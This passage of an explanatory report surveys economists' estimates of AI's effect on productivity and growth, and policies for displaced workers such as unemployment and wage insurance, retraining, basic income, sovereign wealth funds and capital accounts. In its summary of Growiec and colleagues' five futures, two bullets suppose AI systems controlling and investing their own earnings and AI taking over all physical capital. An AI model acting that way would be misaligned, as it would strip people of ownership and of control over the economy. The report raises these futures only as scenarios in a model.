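He started from an estimate that tasks exposed to AI account for 20 percent of GDP. He assumed that firms would find it profitable to automate 23 percent of those tasks within the decade, a figure from research on computer vision. The automated tasks would then account for 4.6 percent of GDP. Trials of AI tools for writing and customer service pointed to average savings of 27 percent on labor costs. Labor accounts for 53.5 percent of the value of the exposed tasks, so the saving on a task's total cost is a little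 over 14 percent. Multiplying 4.6 percent by that saving gives a rise in TFP of 0.66 percent over ten years, or 0.07 percentage point a year.

Acemoglu thought even this was probably too high, because the trials covered tasks that are easy to learn and check, and AI would save less on harder ones. In June 2026 he still gave a figure of about 0.55 percent over a decade (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse*). He expected firms to automate about 5 percent of tasks profitably in the near term, which would raise GDP by 1 or 1.5 percent.

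Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put different numbers into the same formula and got a result ten times as large. The web tool MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, from a research center that Acemoglu co-directs, sets their inputs beside his and those of Korinek and colleagues:

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Korinek and colleagues, modest case |
|---|---|---|---|
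| Tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Share of those tasks that AI takes on | 23% | 50% | 20% |
| Average saving | 27% | 40% | 0.30 (in logarithms) |
| Labor share | 53.5% | 57% | 60% |
| TFP gain | 0.66% over 10 years | 6.8% over 10 years | 0.7% over 6 years |

No single input explains the gap. If Acemoglu had changed only the exposure figure to the higher one, his answer would have been 2 percent. The higher share of profitable tasks alone would have given 1.4 percent, and the higher saving alone about 1 percent. Each difference is an ordinary disagreement about thin evidence, but the differences compound because the formula multiplies the inputs. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, also compared AI with past technological revolutions, a method that needs none of these inputs, and arrived at 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year.

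Acemoglu's inputs describe the AI of 2023 and early 2024, and AI systems have improved a great deal since. Adoption so far is more consistent with his estimate. Korinek and colleagues' starting values for mid-2026 imply that people do about 1.4 percent of all work with AI (0.14 × 0.10), well below the 4.6 percent that Acemoglu allowed for a full decade. But in their substantial case, this share reaches 12 percent by 2030, so his estimate could look too low within a few years.

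According to Digital Today, Acemoglu said in a May 2026 interview with MIT Technology Review that his view had changed little in two years, since studies had yet to show a clear effect of AI on employment or layoffs. He named AI agents as something to watch. In *Will AI Replace Workers? Not If We Build It Right*, a July 2026 essay that Huxiu (2026) published in Chinese translation, he predicted that AI would be able to fully take over less than 5 percent of work in the next ten years. Economists at the Federal Reserve also see little effect so far. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) attributes the recent pickup in US productivity to causes that predate the spread of generative AI.

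The formula counts only savings on work that people already do, leaving out new products and faster scientific research, which could matter more. Acemoglu told Fortune that AI would raise productivity much more if it let workers do things they could not do before, but he doubts the industry is heading that way. A small productivity gain also does not guarantee mild effects on workers. In the same interview, he called for more attention to displacement and inequality. The "so-so" technology he described with Restrepo cuts labor income while adding little to output.

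### Why fast AI may not mean fast growth

Suppose a project takes 100 hours and AI does 30 hours of that work instantly. The project still takes 70 hours, so output per hour rises by 43 percent. That is a large gain, but a better AI can add to it only by taking over some of the remaining 70 hours.

Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, applies this reasoning to the whole economy in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). He calls the slow tasks weak links. People now have about 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive, because computers sped up calculation while people still make the decisions. Output per person in the United States has grown at roughly 2 percent a year for 150 years, through electricity, semiconductors and the internet. Each new technology seems to have replaced the fading contribution of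 earlier ones. Dynan and colleagues point out that if AI does the same, or if public resistance holds it back, it will raise no significant new issues for budget policy.

Estimates of AI's effect on growth can be very low when they account for weak links. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) reports that Jones and Christopher Tonetti calculated that AI would make output only 4 percent higher by 2040, and that a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. *growth effects of ai modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a post on the economics blog Conversable Economist, draws a similar lesson from Jones's article.

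Jones considers both a great acceleration and business as usual possible over the next 25 to 30 years, but expects something in between. He thinks growth could exceed 5 percent a year if AI eventually automates nearly all the weak links. He finished the article before Anthropic approached him about a job, and he has been on its payroll since June 30, 2026. He also co-authored the Anthropic model, so that model and this article are not independent of each other.

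The 150-year record is weaker evidence than it sounds because it covers only a handful of major technologies, none of which could do cognitive work in general. It does show that a technology can be used almost everywhere without raising the growth rate.

Slow adoption adds to the delay. Acemoglu's July essay gives the example of Dragon NaturallySpeaking, a speech recognition program that already transcribed with 95 percent accuracy in 1997. Consumers got little from it for two decades because of corporate takeovers, poor marketing and compatibility problems. Caution slows adoption further where mistakes are dangerous. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) argued that in such fields the use of AI lags decades behind its invention.

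Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) update this argument in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and call it transformative, but they think its effects will spread only as fast as people and organizations change. For instance, AI may well find candidate drugs faster, but clinical trials would still take years. Unlike many who make this point, they also ask how to make drug testing faster, and they criticize those who treat today's professions and rules as fixed. They want serious reform of institutions and much more investment in society's ability to withstand shocks.

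### Doubts about double-digit growth

Several people at AI companies expect the economy to grow by 10 percent a year or more. The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas consider that extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), they advise readers to think about how rich they expect society to be before thinking about growth rates. An economy that grows 4.7 percent a year doubles in 15 years. At 16.6 percent, it becomes ten times as large in 15 years and a hundred times as large in 30.

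They accept that explosive growth is possible in theory. A textbook growth model produces it once machines can replace labor, because labor is then no longer a bottleneck. In practice, they argue, five things would all have to happen:

- AI automates work quickly and throughout the economy.
- People keep spending heavily on what AI has automated, instead of shifting their money to things that still need human workers or scarce materials.
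- Customers can afford the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much of the gain.
- AI automates research and so makes technology itself advance explosively.

The second condition is the weak-link argument applied to buyers. When recorded music becomes nearly free, for example, people may spend more on concerts. The third is the spending problem that the model of Korinek and colleagues leaves out. Moll and Imas have backed their view with a bet that US real GDP per person will grow by less than 15 percent in every year through 2033. The bet is safer than their claim about 10 percent, because if growth reached 12 percent, the claim would be wrong but they could still win the bet.

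Their essay gives less support to the mild case than its title suggests. They call growth of 4 to 5 percent, at least double the current rate, a much more reasonable baseline. Growth is close to that in Korinek and colleagues' substantial case, where the labor share drops sharply. So a reader could accept the whole essay, rule out the extreme case, and still expect a large shift of income from workers to owners.

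### Unemployment insurance

Unemployment insurance gives people time to look for work. US states typically replace about half of a laid-off worker's former wage, up to a cap, for as long as 26 weeks. More weeks become available when unemployment is high, though often late. The standard objection is that people look less hard for a job while they receive benefits. This is difficult to test because governments extend benefits when jobs are scarce, so longer benefits and high unemployment occur together even if the benefits don't cause the unemployment.

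Chodorow-Reich, Coglianese and Karabarbounis solved this problem in *The Macro Effects of Unemployment Benefit Extensions* (2019) by using errors in the data. The law tied extensions to each state's estimated unemployment rate, and statisticians later revised many of the estimates. Some states had therefore given workers extra weeks of benefits because of an error, while others with the same true unemployment rate had not. The economists compared these states and concluded that the extensions during the Great Recession, which reached 99 weeks in some states, raised the national unemployment rate by at most 0.3 percentage point. Anthropic cites this result in its June framework and adds that extended benefits helped families keep up essential spending.

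That evidence comes from recessions, after which employers started hiring again. If AI permanently reduces demand for a skill, extra weeks of benefits delay the loss of income but don't help the worker move into a different occupation. The program also does little for some of the people AI is likely to hurt. Someone who earned $2,000 a week in a state that caps benefits at $500 gets only a quarter of that pay. New graduates who can't find a first job usually get nothing because they have no former wage to insure. Anthropic suggests monthly payments for such people after they have searched for some time, but only when unemployment reaches about 10 percent.

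Many states run unemployment insurance on old computer systems that could not keep up with the number of claims in the pandemic. These states took months to carry out emergency extensions and paid out billions of dollars improperly. Modernizing the systems would be useful in every scenario, including one in which AI has no effect on jobs.

### Wage insurance

A displaced worker who finds a new job often earns less in it. Wage insurance makes up part of the difference for a limited time. Unlike unemployment benefits, which stop when people go back to work, it rewards them for doing so. The main US version was part of Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), a federal program for people who lost jobs because of imports. It covered workers aged 50 or over whose new job paid less than $50,000 a year, and it paid half the lost wages, up to a total of $10,000 over two years. A machinist whose pay fell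 from $48,000 to $38,000 would have received $5,000 a year.

*Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) compares people who lost a job shortly before turning 50 with those who lost one shortly after. The two groups are similar, except that only the older one could get the payments. Eligible workers were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job during the first two years, and their total earnings over four years were about a quarter higher. Most of the gain came from returning to work sooner. The government saved enough on unemployment benefits and collected enough extra income tax to cover the cost of the program.

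Results elsewhere were less encouraging. In the 1990s Canada's Earnings Supplement Project offered displaced workers 75 percent of their lost earnings for up to two years if they found a full-time job within 26 weeks. Researchers assigned the offer at random, which is a stronger design than relying on an age limit. The effect on employment was small. Germany offered a similar supplement to older workers in the 2000s, but few people claimed it, and evaluators could not show that it raised employment.

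The American result is promising, but it comes only from older workers hit by import competition, so nobody knows how a 30-year-old analyst would respond. The $50,000 limit would also exclude many office workers, who may lose $40,000 a year and still earn too much to qualify. And wage insurance usually pays only people who have lost a job, so it would not help those who keep their jobs while AI pushes down their pay, as in the flexible-wage version of the extreme case.

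### Training for particular employers and sectors

Governments have a mixed record with general retraining. Sector-based programs instead choose an industry that is hiring locally, ask employers what skills they need, screen applicants, train them for a specific occupation and help place them in jobs.

Katz, Roth and colleagues reviewed randomized trials of four sectoral employment programs in *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (2020). Each trial chose participants by lottery from suitable applicants, so any later difference in pay should come from the program. Participants, mostly low-wage workers without a college degree, earned roughly 12 to 34 percent more after training than applicants who weren't chosen, and the gains lasted. The gains came mainly from work in better-paid occupations and industries, and less from higher employment.

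These results are among the best in the field, but they are hard to extend to workers displaced by AI. The programs were small and turned away applicants who seemed unlikely to finish. An accountant with 20 years' experience starts from a much higher wage than their trainees did and may find no short course that restores it. Per Scholas in New York, one of the most successful programs, trained people for computer support jobs. That was sensible in the 2010s, but computer support is the kind of cognitive work that AI affects first, so even a program with an excellent record could now train people for the wrong occupation.

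These gains are harder to match in large public programs. A national evaluation of federal job services by the research firm Mathematica, published between 2008 and 2017, found that career counseling and help with job searches raised earnings modestly. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) warns against treating "let's train everyone for the jobs of the future" as a silver bullet. Brookings sees more promise in funded apprenticeships, which have support in both US parties, and in filling existing shortages of nurses and skilled tradespeople.

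### Trade Adjustment Assistance and an AI version

Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) is the nearest precedent for a program aimed at one cause of job loss. Workers, or a union or employer on their behalf, petitioned the Labor Department, where an investigator decided whether imports had contributed importantly to the layoffs. If so, everyone in the group could get funding for training, longer income support and help with looking for work or moving. Congress let the program's authority to accept new groups lapse in 2022.

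Two evaluations of Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) came to different conclusions. Mathematica (2012) matched TAA participants with similar unemployment benefit claimants and found that participants earned less four years after losing their jobs. Training had kept them out of work, and their new jobs did not make up for the lost earnings. This comparison could make TAA look worse than it is if people who expect a hard time finding work are more likely to enroll.

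Hyman, in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018), avoided this problem. Groups of workers were assigned to investigators almost at random, and some investigators approved more petitions than others. By comparing groups that drew lenient and strict investigators, Hyman estimated that workers gave up about $10,000 in income while they trained and were about $50,000 ahead after ten years, though their yearly advantage had disappeared by then. Part of the disagreement comes from timing, because an evaluation that stops after four years includes most of the cost of training but misses some of the benefit.

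Two proposals would adapt the model to AI. Anthropic's October 2025 list describes an "AI insurance" for people who lose jobs to AI, suggested by the economist Ioana Marinescu, and a program by Suchet Mittal and Sam Manning called Automation Adjustment Assistance. The second would start at about $700 million a year and grow or shrink with displacement. Even in the modest case of Korinek and colleagues, unemployment rises by 0.1 percentage point, which is about 170,000 people in a labor force of some 170 million. Shared among them, $700 million comes to roughly $4,100 each, less than half of what the training grant on the same list would pay an employer per trainee. Whether the program provided enough help would therefore depend on how quickly it could grow.

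### Proving that AI caused a layoff

An AI version of TAA would need a test for who qualifies. That test would be harder to apply than the one for imports, which customs officers count at the border, because no one tracks when software takes over part of a job.

Company statements are poor evidence of whether AI caused a layoff. In May 2026 Meta laid off 8,000 employees and cited a pivot to AI. Brookings reports that observers described such announcements by tech companies either as a sign of things to come or as "AI washing", meaning that companies blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, perhaps because they had overhired. It also notes that economists have no consensus on AI's job effects so far, partly because those effects are hard to separate from everything else affecting the economy. If public money depended on the cause of a layoff, employers and workers would both gain from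 blaming AI, but a company that faced a tax or penalty for automating would have reason to deny that AI was the cause.

Indirect losses are even more difficult. A translation agency that never bought AI may close because its clients now use it themselves. When firms shed jobs by not replacing people who quit, there is no layoff to certify, and the applicants who never got hired could not name the employer or the technology responsible.

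Martha Gimbel, a co-founder of the Budget Lab at Yale University, argues for relying on general programs instead of building AI-specific ones. The attribution problem is a strong reason to agree with her, because general programs can start paying people without first investigating why they lost work. A cashier whose store has closed and a copywriter whose clients have switched to AI also both need income and a way into another job, and it would be odd to help the copywriter more. General programs remain useful if the next shock is a pandemic or a trade war, and governments can improve them without first settling how disruptive AI will be.

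Targeted programs have some advantages. Existing benefits end too soon for someone whose occupation is disappearing, and extending them for every unemployed person costs more than extending them for a few. Voters may also accept a generous program more readily if they can see who caused the harm and who is paying. A government could get some of these advantages without judging the cause of each job loss by giving extra help to everyone who loses a job in a fast-shrinking occupation or region. Some people who lost their jobs for unrelated reasons would then receive more than the law intended, but that seems tolerable.

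### Licensing reform and job matching

Licensing rules can keep workers from moving into growing occupations. About 24 percent of US workers hold a license or certification, and requirements often differ by state. *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in US States* (Kleiner and Soltas, 2023) compares occupations that some states license and others do not, and finds that licensing raises wages and reduces employment. Consumers value licensed services somewhat more, but not enough to offset the losses from licensing, so workers and consumers together lose about 12 percent of what the occupation is worth to them.

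Anthropic proposes federal money for states that recognize each other's licenses or shorten the path to qualifying, while keeping the rules on what licensed workers may do. This costs little and would help in any scenario with a shortage of nurses or electricians. It would help slowly, because a displaced office worker still has to learn the trade. It would also hold down the pay of people already in those occupations, who would probably resist. Kleiner and Soltas's estimate covers only occupations that some states leave unlicensed, so it provides little evidence about surgeons or pilots.

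Job matching tackles a different obstacle, which is that people tend to search for the kind of job they have just lost. In an experiment in Edinburgh, Belot, Kircher and Muller (2019) invited about 300 job seekers to search for work on a special website once a week for 12 weeks. Half of them also saw suggestions for other occupations, based on where people with similar backgrounds had found work. The job seekers who saw suggestions considered a wider range of jobs and got more interviews, especially if they had been searching narrowly.

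Larger trials of job recommendations in several countries have found modest effects on employment. The recommendations also depend on past moves between occupations, which become a worse guide if AI changes which occupations are hiring. A small trial also cannot detect whether people who get better advice take jobs that others would have had, which may happen when vacancies are scarce. Crépon and colleagues (2013) tested this in France by varying the share of young job seekers in each area who received placement help, and found that part of the gain for those who got help came at the expense of those who did not.

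### If the destination jobs are automated too

Apart from unemployment insurance, all these programs help only if employers somewhere want more workers. Critics argue that by the time people have trained for a new occupation, AI may be able to do that work too. A bookkeeper who loses a job to AI and retrains as a paralegal could then lose the second job the same way. Anthropic accepts the point in its June framework, which states that if AI becomes a general substitute for human labor, realistic combinations of retraining, job matching and help with moving may fail to restore full employment.

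Training can pay off even if the new job eventually disappears. Hyman estimates that TAA left workers $50,000 ahead after they gave up $10,000 in income during training, which implies about $60,000 in extra earnings afterward. Spread over about eight years, that is $7,500 a year, so a worker recovers the lost income within two years of starting the new job. The public cost of the course takes longer to recover. A short course tied to an actual vacancy can still be worthwhile if automation is fairly rapid, but a three-year qualification is much riskier.

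The number of people who have to change occupations also matters. In Korinek and colleagues' substantial case, other occupations absorb most of the displaced cognitive workers. In their extreme case, cognitive employment falls more than five times as far, and any room in other occupations depends on robots not doing manual work. Weak links protect workers only while people remain the best way to do the slow tasks. Jones expects that to last a long time, which would make retraining a reasonable bet for most of a career. Someone who expects capable robots by the early 2030s, as the IMF exercise assumed, would spend less on retraining and more on income support that doesn't depend on finding another job.

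## The case for major disruption and new ways to share income and ownership

People who expect major disruption think AI will eventually do nearly everything employers pay people to do, including the jobs that displaced workers retrain for. Most people live on their own wages, on a relative's, or on pensions and benefits that governments fund largely by taxing wages. If wages can no longer support them, people will need another source of income, either cash from the government or earnings from capital they own.

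### Why labor could lose its value this time

Machines have taken over human work for centuries, yet labor has stayed valuable. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, explain why AI might be different. AI learns from examples how to do many things that people can do but cannot put into rules, such as making a compelling argument or recognizing a friend in a baby photograph. Earlier machines followed procedures that someone had to write out in advance, which left those tasks to people.

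The loss of all valuable expertise is one of two scenarios that Autor and Thompson consider. In the other, people still have skills worth paying for, but the skills in demand change quickly. That could also be painful, because the people who benefit from new kinds of expertise are usually not the ones whose expertise has become obsolete. In the Industrial Revolution, working-class living standards took five decades to start rising.

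*Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) examines what general automation would do to incomes. The economist Thomas Piketty claims that wealth becomes ever more concentrated because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past. A worker with two hands gets little from a third hammer, so as the wealthy accumulated capital, each additional machine earned its owner less, and the workers who used the machines earned more. A review of 2,419 published estimates supports this account for the United States. But robots that run and build other robots wouldn't need more workers. Additional machines would keep their value, and capital's share of income would rise toward 100 percent.

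Income would then depend on who owns the machines. In 2023, the wealthiest 1 percent of Americans owned 54 percent of the public shares held by US households, the next 9 percent owned 39 percent, the next 40 percent owned 6 percent, and the bottom half owned 1 percent. Suppose 100 people own capital in these proportions and together receive 100 units of income, all from that capital. The richest person receives 54 units, and each person in the bottom half receives 0.02. If output grew tenfold, each person in the bottom half would receive 0.2, a fifth of the original average of 1 unit. The example leaves out taxes, benefits and any remaining wages, but it shows why growth alone might not help the bottom half.

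About half of the wealth of poorer Americans is in housing, and Trammell and Patel doubt that automation would add much to the value of a cheap house. Many of the companies likely to gain most are private, which keeps small investors out. Private firms held 8 percent of US corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 percent now.

Dynan and colleagues assume far weaker AI, but in their worst case all the additional income still goes to capital owners in the richest fifth of the population.

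In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) examines two claims from Trammell and Patel's essay, either of which a reader can accept without the other. The first is that labor's share of income will go to zero. The second is that, if that happens, a progressive global tax on capital is essentially the only way to keep inequality from becoming extreme.

The first depends on what people buy once machine-made goods become plentiful. If they shift their spending to things that only people can provide, as Moll and Imas expect, labor keeps a large share of income. Trammell and Patel reply that some human jobs can survive without changing the result, as long as customers accept the machine-made alternative. Nobody has good evidence on how customers would behave.

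Capital flight is a problem for the second claim, as Trammell and Patel acknowledge. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, one of them raises its tax, and all new investment goes to the other. With a 5 percent return, the low-tax country has twice as much of the investor's capital as the other after around a decade. With a 100 percent return, this happens within a year. This is a strong argument for international agreement and for schemes in which citizens own part of the capital, because owners receive dividends wherever the company moves.

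### Five futures and the policies that work in them

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, compare the proposed remedies within one model. Output requires physical capital, including computer chips and robots, as well as thinking, which either people or AI software can supply. Physical capital and thinking are of little use without each other, so whichever is scarcer earns a growing part of the income. They consider five futures:

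- AI remains a tool. Human thinking stays scarce, so workers keep a stable share of income. The share that goes to AI software rises for a time and then shrinks toward zero as software becomes abundant.
- AI fully automates some essential tasks. People move to the remaining tasks, where their work is scarce and well paid. Output rises more than in the first future and high inequality may last longer, but the long-run shares are the same.
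- Transformative AI can do every essential task. Software can copy itself onto any available hardware, so hardware is what runs short. Physical capital's share of income approaches 100 percent, while the shares of human work and AI software approach zero.
- AI systems control their own earnings and invest them. An AI economy grows alongside a human one that stagnates. Inequality among people may even fall, but they own a shrinking part of the whole.
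- AI takes over all physical capital, and human policies on redistribution no longer matter. Growiec and colleagues leave this future out of their policy analysis.

A formula from the paper explains why the third future is so unequal. Leaving aside AI software and any tendency for the same people to be both skilled and wealthy, it is:

inequality = (capital share)² × inequality of capital + (labor share)² × inequality of skills

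Suppose the capital share is 0.4, the labor share is 0.6, and inequality, measured as a variance, is 4 for capital and 1 for skills. Overall inequality is 0.16 × 4 + 0.36 × 1 = 1. If the capital share rises to 1, overall inequality rises to 4, although neither capital nor skills have become more concentrated.

The paper's long-run policy results are nearly the same under partial and full automation:

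| Policy | Inequality in what people own | Inequality in income after taxes and transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic capital (everyone gets a share of capital) | Lower | Lower |
| Tax on capital or computing hardware, paid out as universal basic income (UBI) | Unchanged | Lower |
| Auctioned permits to build robots and computing hardware, paid out as UBI | Unchanged | Lower |
| Energy or land tax, paid out as UBI | Unchanged | Lower, but the effect is weaker or less certain |
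| Consumption tax, paid out as UBI | Unchanged | Lower, but the effect is weaker or less certain |
| Tax on AI software or tokens, paid out as UBI | Unchanged | Unchanged |

A token tax does worst because it falls on software, whose share of income eventually vanishes. In the short run, though, it could reduce inequality more than a capital tax, because fewer people own AI software than own other capital. A consumption tax falls on workers as well as owners. Permits work much like a capital tax, but companies must buy them before they build anything, which makes evasion harder. Basic capital is the only policy in the table that changes who owns the machines.

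These results follow from the model's assumptions, and the paper gives no estimates of their size, so "lower" could mean a large change or a trivial one. The conclusion about token taxes also depends on competition driving down the price of AI software. The model leaves market power open, and a few companies that kept prices high could continue to earn a large share from software.

A UBI by itself leaves the dollar gap between rich and poor unchanged, but it reduces the ratio between their incomes. If one person has 10 and another has 90, and both receive 50 from an outside source, the richer person goes from having nine times as much as the poorer person to having 2.3 times as much. Growiec and colleagues find that a UBI by itself leaves inequality unchanged, so any effect depends on how the government pays for it, but this is true only of the gap in dollars.

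### Universal basic income

A universal basic income would pay everyone the same amount, whether or not they work. Semafor reports that Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who both run AI companies, support versions of the idea. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, calls direct payments an insurance policy against disruption from AI.

The first objection to a universal basic income is its cost. Nayebi (2025), in *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income*, calculates how productive AI would have to be for its profits alone to fund one. Equal payments also match people's losses poorly. A payment of $1,000 a month would replace 15 percent of a lost $80,000 salary, and someone who had lost nothing would receive the same amount. Democracy Journal's *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age* objects to equal payments for this reason and proposes spending the money on creating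 jobs instead.

Another objection is that people will stop working. In *Government Won't Help the AI Job Transition*, Solon and Gramm warn that expanded safety nets could idle millions of workers. Trials give this only limited support. Growiec and colleagues conclude from the research that cash payments have generally reduced work only slightly, while improving well-being and income security.

According to the Economic Security Project, Altman helped fund one of the largest American trials of guaranteed income. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) report its results in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*. For three years, 1,000 low-income people in Texas and Illinois received $1,000 a month, while a comparison group of 2,000 received $50 a month. The larger payment reduced the share of people working by about 2 percentage points and working time by a little over an hour a week.

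Such trials may be a poor guide to a national program. Recipients know that the money will end, so few will give up a career for it. There are too few recipients to affect local rents or wages, and nobody in their town pays higher taxes to fund the payments. A permanent payment to everyone could discourage work more than a trial does, or less if the extra spending created jobs.

Alaska provides some evidence on how a permanent payment affects work, though its payment is far too small to live on. The state has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, usually between $1,000 and $2,000. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found no effect on overall employment, although more people worked part-time.

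The trials also took place where jobs existed. If there are few jobs, it matters much less whether cash discourages people from working. The harder problem is whether the payment is enough to live on for decades, which no trial has tested.

### Marinescu's two-part safety net

In *Resilient by Design* (2025), Marinescu, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania who sits on Anthropic's economic advisory council, proposes running a conditional program and a universal one side by side. The conditional program, AI Adjustment Insurance, would give workers displaced by AI longer unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance. The universal program, a Digital Dividend, would use a tax on the digital sector to give everyone a small cash payment.

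In the mild case, the insurance provides most of the support and the dividend stays small. If jobs become scarce throughout the economy, the government enlarges the dividend, and encouraging people to find work becomes less important. The dividend would also reach people the insurance misses, such as graduates who have never had a job.

The insurance still has the problems that come with deciding whether AI caused a layoff, which the dividend avoids. Paying a small dividend early would also make a large one easier to run, because the government would already have a tested list of recipients and a way to send them money. But paying everyone $20 a month would not show that a country can afford $1,000, or that voters will accept the taxes.

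### Sovereign wealth funds

A sovereign wealth fund could buy shares in AI companies, chipmakers and power producers and use the dividends for cash payments or public services. Anthropic's October 2025 list includes such funds and a British proposal for an "AI Bond" that would invest in AI infrastructure and spread the returns across the country. Anthropic has a financial interest in such funds, since a large public buyer would tend to raise the price of AI companies' shares.

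Such a fund acts as a hedge. If AI drives down wages and raises profits, the fund's dividends grow when people most need them. If AI disappoints, the dividends stay small, but most people still have their wages. According to Growiec and colleagues, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) make a similar argument for spreading AI shares widely. Doing so would insure people against uncertainty about AI's effects, and it might let governments avoid taxes that discourage investment.

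The insurance is expensive, though. A fund earning 4 percent a year after inflation would need about $8.5 trillion to pay 340 million Americans $1,000 a year each, which is more than a quarter of annual US output. Norway and Alaska filled their funds with oil money, which the federal government doesn't have. It could borrow to buy shares, but taxpayers would bear the loss if prices fell. Share prices already include the profits investors expect from AI, so the fund would gain only if AI did better than expected.

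Governments could instead require companies to hand over shares. This amounts to a tax, and companies would invest less if they expected the government to demand more shares later. Growiec and colleagues describe a proposal to base how much each company contributes on its sales in the country, so that a company could not reduce its contribution by moving its headquarters abroad.

A fund that buys only listed shares would miss young private companies, which may grow fastest. Trammell and Ho (2026) note in *Controlling the capital after AGI* that a fund is large enough to invest in companies that small savers can't reach. But private companies are hard for outsiders to value, and in 2024 Norway's government refused to let its fund invest in private equity.

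The fund would also have to decide how to use its votes. It could press AI companies on safety, prices or layoffs, or leave those decisions to managers and other shareholders. Leaving them to others would protect companies from political interference but give up much of the control that ownership was supposed to provide. Either way, the government would be regulating companies whose profits fund its citizens' dividends, so it might hesitate to impose a safety rule that would cut the next year's payment.

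The case for a fund is stronger for countries that use AI but don't produce it. Growiec and colleagues point out that AI income flowing abroad can reduce inequality at home, but only because foreigners receive the gains, which leaves the country poorer. Such a country cannot easily tax a foreign company's worldwide profits, but it can buy the company's shares.

### Individual capital accounts

Under universal basic capital, each person owns a share of the nation's capital directly and receives the income from it. The share could be a stake in an index fund or in AI companies. Growiec and colleagues argue that people must not be able to sell their shares or acquire other people's, because otherwise the rich would buy out the poor and inequality would return.

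AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* (2026) reports that Autor and Thompson want governments to start experimenting now because even the most ambitious plans would take decades to spread ownership widely.

An account with a 4 percent return needs $300,000 to pay $12,000 a year. If investments grow by 6 percent a year, a deposit of about $29,000 at birth reaches that amount by age 40. Reaching it by age 18 takes a deposit of about $105,000. Under a 2025 law, the US government deposits $1,000 for each child born from 2025 through 2028. At the same growth rate, that deposit would be worth about $2,900 when the child turns 18.

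The account could grow much faster in the major case. Trammell and Patel think returns in a fully automated economy could be many times higher than 5 percent. At 30 percent a year, the same $1,000 would grow to about $112,000 by age 18, although wealthy families' much larger holdings would grow at least as fast.

The main weakness is that an account opened at birth does nothing for a 45-year-old who loses a job in 2030. Covering today's workers would take much larger deposits, which again raises the question of how to fund them. Those workers would also need cash until the accounts had grown.

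### Whether ownership lasts longer than a cash payment

AI Frontiers argues that a UBI needs "perpetual political will", while shares are durable property. Trammell and Ho rank the schemes by how much control they give citizens over capital. With a UBI, people can vote for politicians who tax companies. With a sovereign wealth fund, the state can also vote as a shareholder. With individual shares, citizens vote as shareholders and collect dividends directly. As an extreme illustration, Trammell and Ho imagine giving people devices that could switch off machines they own, much as workers withhold their labor in a strike.

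*By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that societies have less incentive to care about people once machines can replace their labor. Growiec and colleagues also warn that if a capital tax funds the UBI, owners have a reason to hide their wealth and to lobby for a payment that grows more slowly than their own income.

But Trammell and Ho also point out that rich countries already make large, lasting transfers to people whose work employers don't value highly, especially the elderly. US Social Security has paid retirement benefits since 1940, and Congress has trimmed it but never come close to abolishing it.

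Experience with public funds and accounts is mixed as well. State ownership has protected Alaska's fund since 1976 but has given residents no secure claim to its income. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the dividend, and the next year the state's supreme court ruled that the dividend has to compete for money in the annual budget like other spending.

Individual accounts did better in Britain. From 2005 the government gave children at least £250 each for a Child Trust Fund, an investment account they could withdraw from at 18. A new government stopped the payments for later births in 2011, but children who already had accounts kept their accounts. Individual accounts are not always safe, however. In 2010 and 2011 Hungary's government pushed about three million people to transfer their private pension savings to the state by threatening their rights to a state pension.

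So individual ownership seems to protect people who already have an account, though not against a determined government. It does little for people still waiting for an account. A sovereign wealth fund may be no safer than a tax-funded benefit, unless the law gives citizens an enforceable right to the dividend. Any rule against selling shares also weakens the claim that they are ordinary property, because the legislature would set the terms on which people hold them. None of these cases involves the situation that supporters of ownership fear most, in which a government no longer needs its citizens' labor.

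### Whether people need work as well as income

All the schemes so far replace pay, but people who lose a job may also lose purpose, status and a daily routine. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on people who live without ordinary employment, and cites a US poll in which 67 percent of respondents said that people need jobs to have purpose and dignity. Its authors work at Google DeepMind, which develops AI.

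A study of plant closures in Denmark found that displaced workers were 79 percent more likely to die in the year they lost their jobs, and the risk was still 11 percent higher 20 years later. Denmark has a strong welfare system, so generous benefits evidently don't prevent all the harm of losing a job.

*The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam et al., 2022) randomly assigned 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh to paid work, cash of equal value or neither. Work improved mental well-being substantially more than cash did, and 66 percent of those employed were willing to continue for a time without pay. The result is convincing for people in a camp, where there is little else to do, but it may not carry over to places where people have clubs, hobbies and families to fill their time.

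Some people do well without a job. Over 90 percent of US retirees say they are satisfied with their lives. The 20 to 30 percent who feel they were forced to retire fare worse, much as unemployed people do. In a German study, unemployed people became significantly more satisfied with their lives when they retired, although their income and daily routine hardly changed. Their social position did improve, because nobody expects a retired person to be looking for work.

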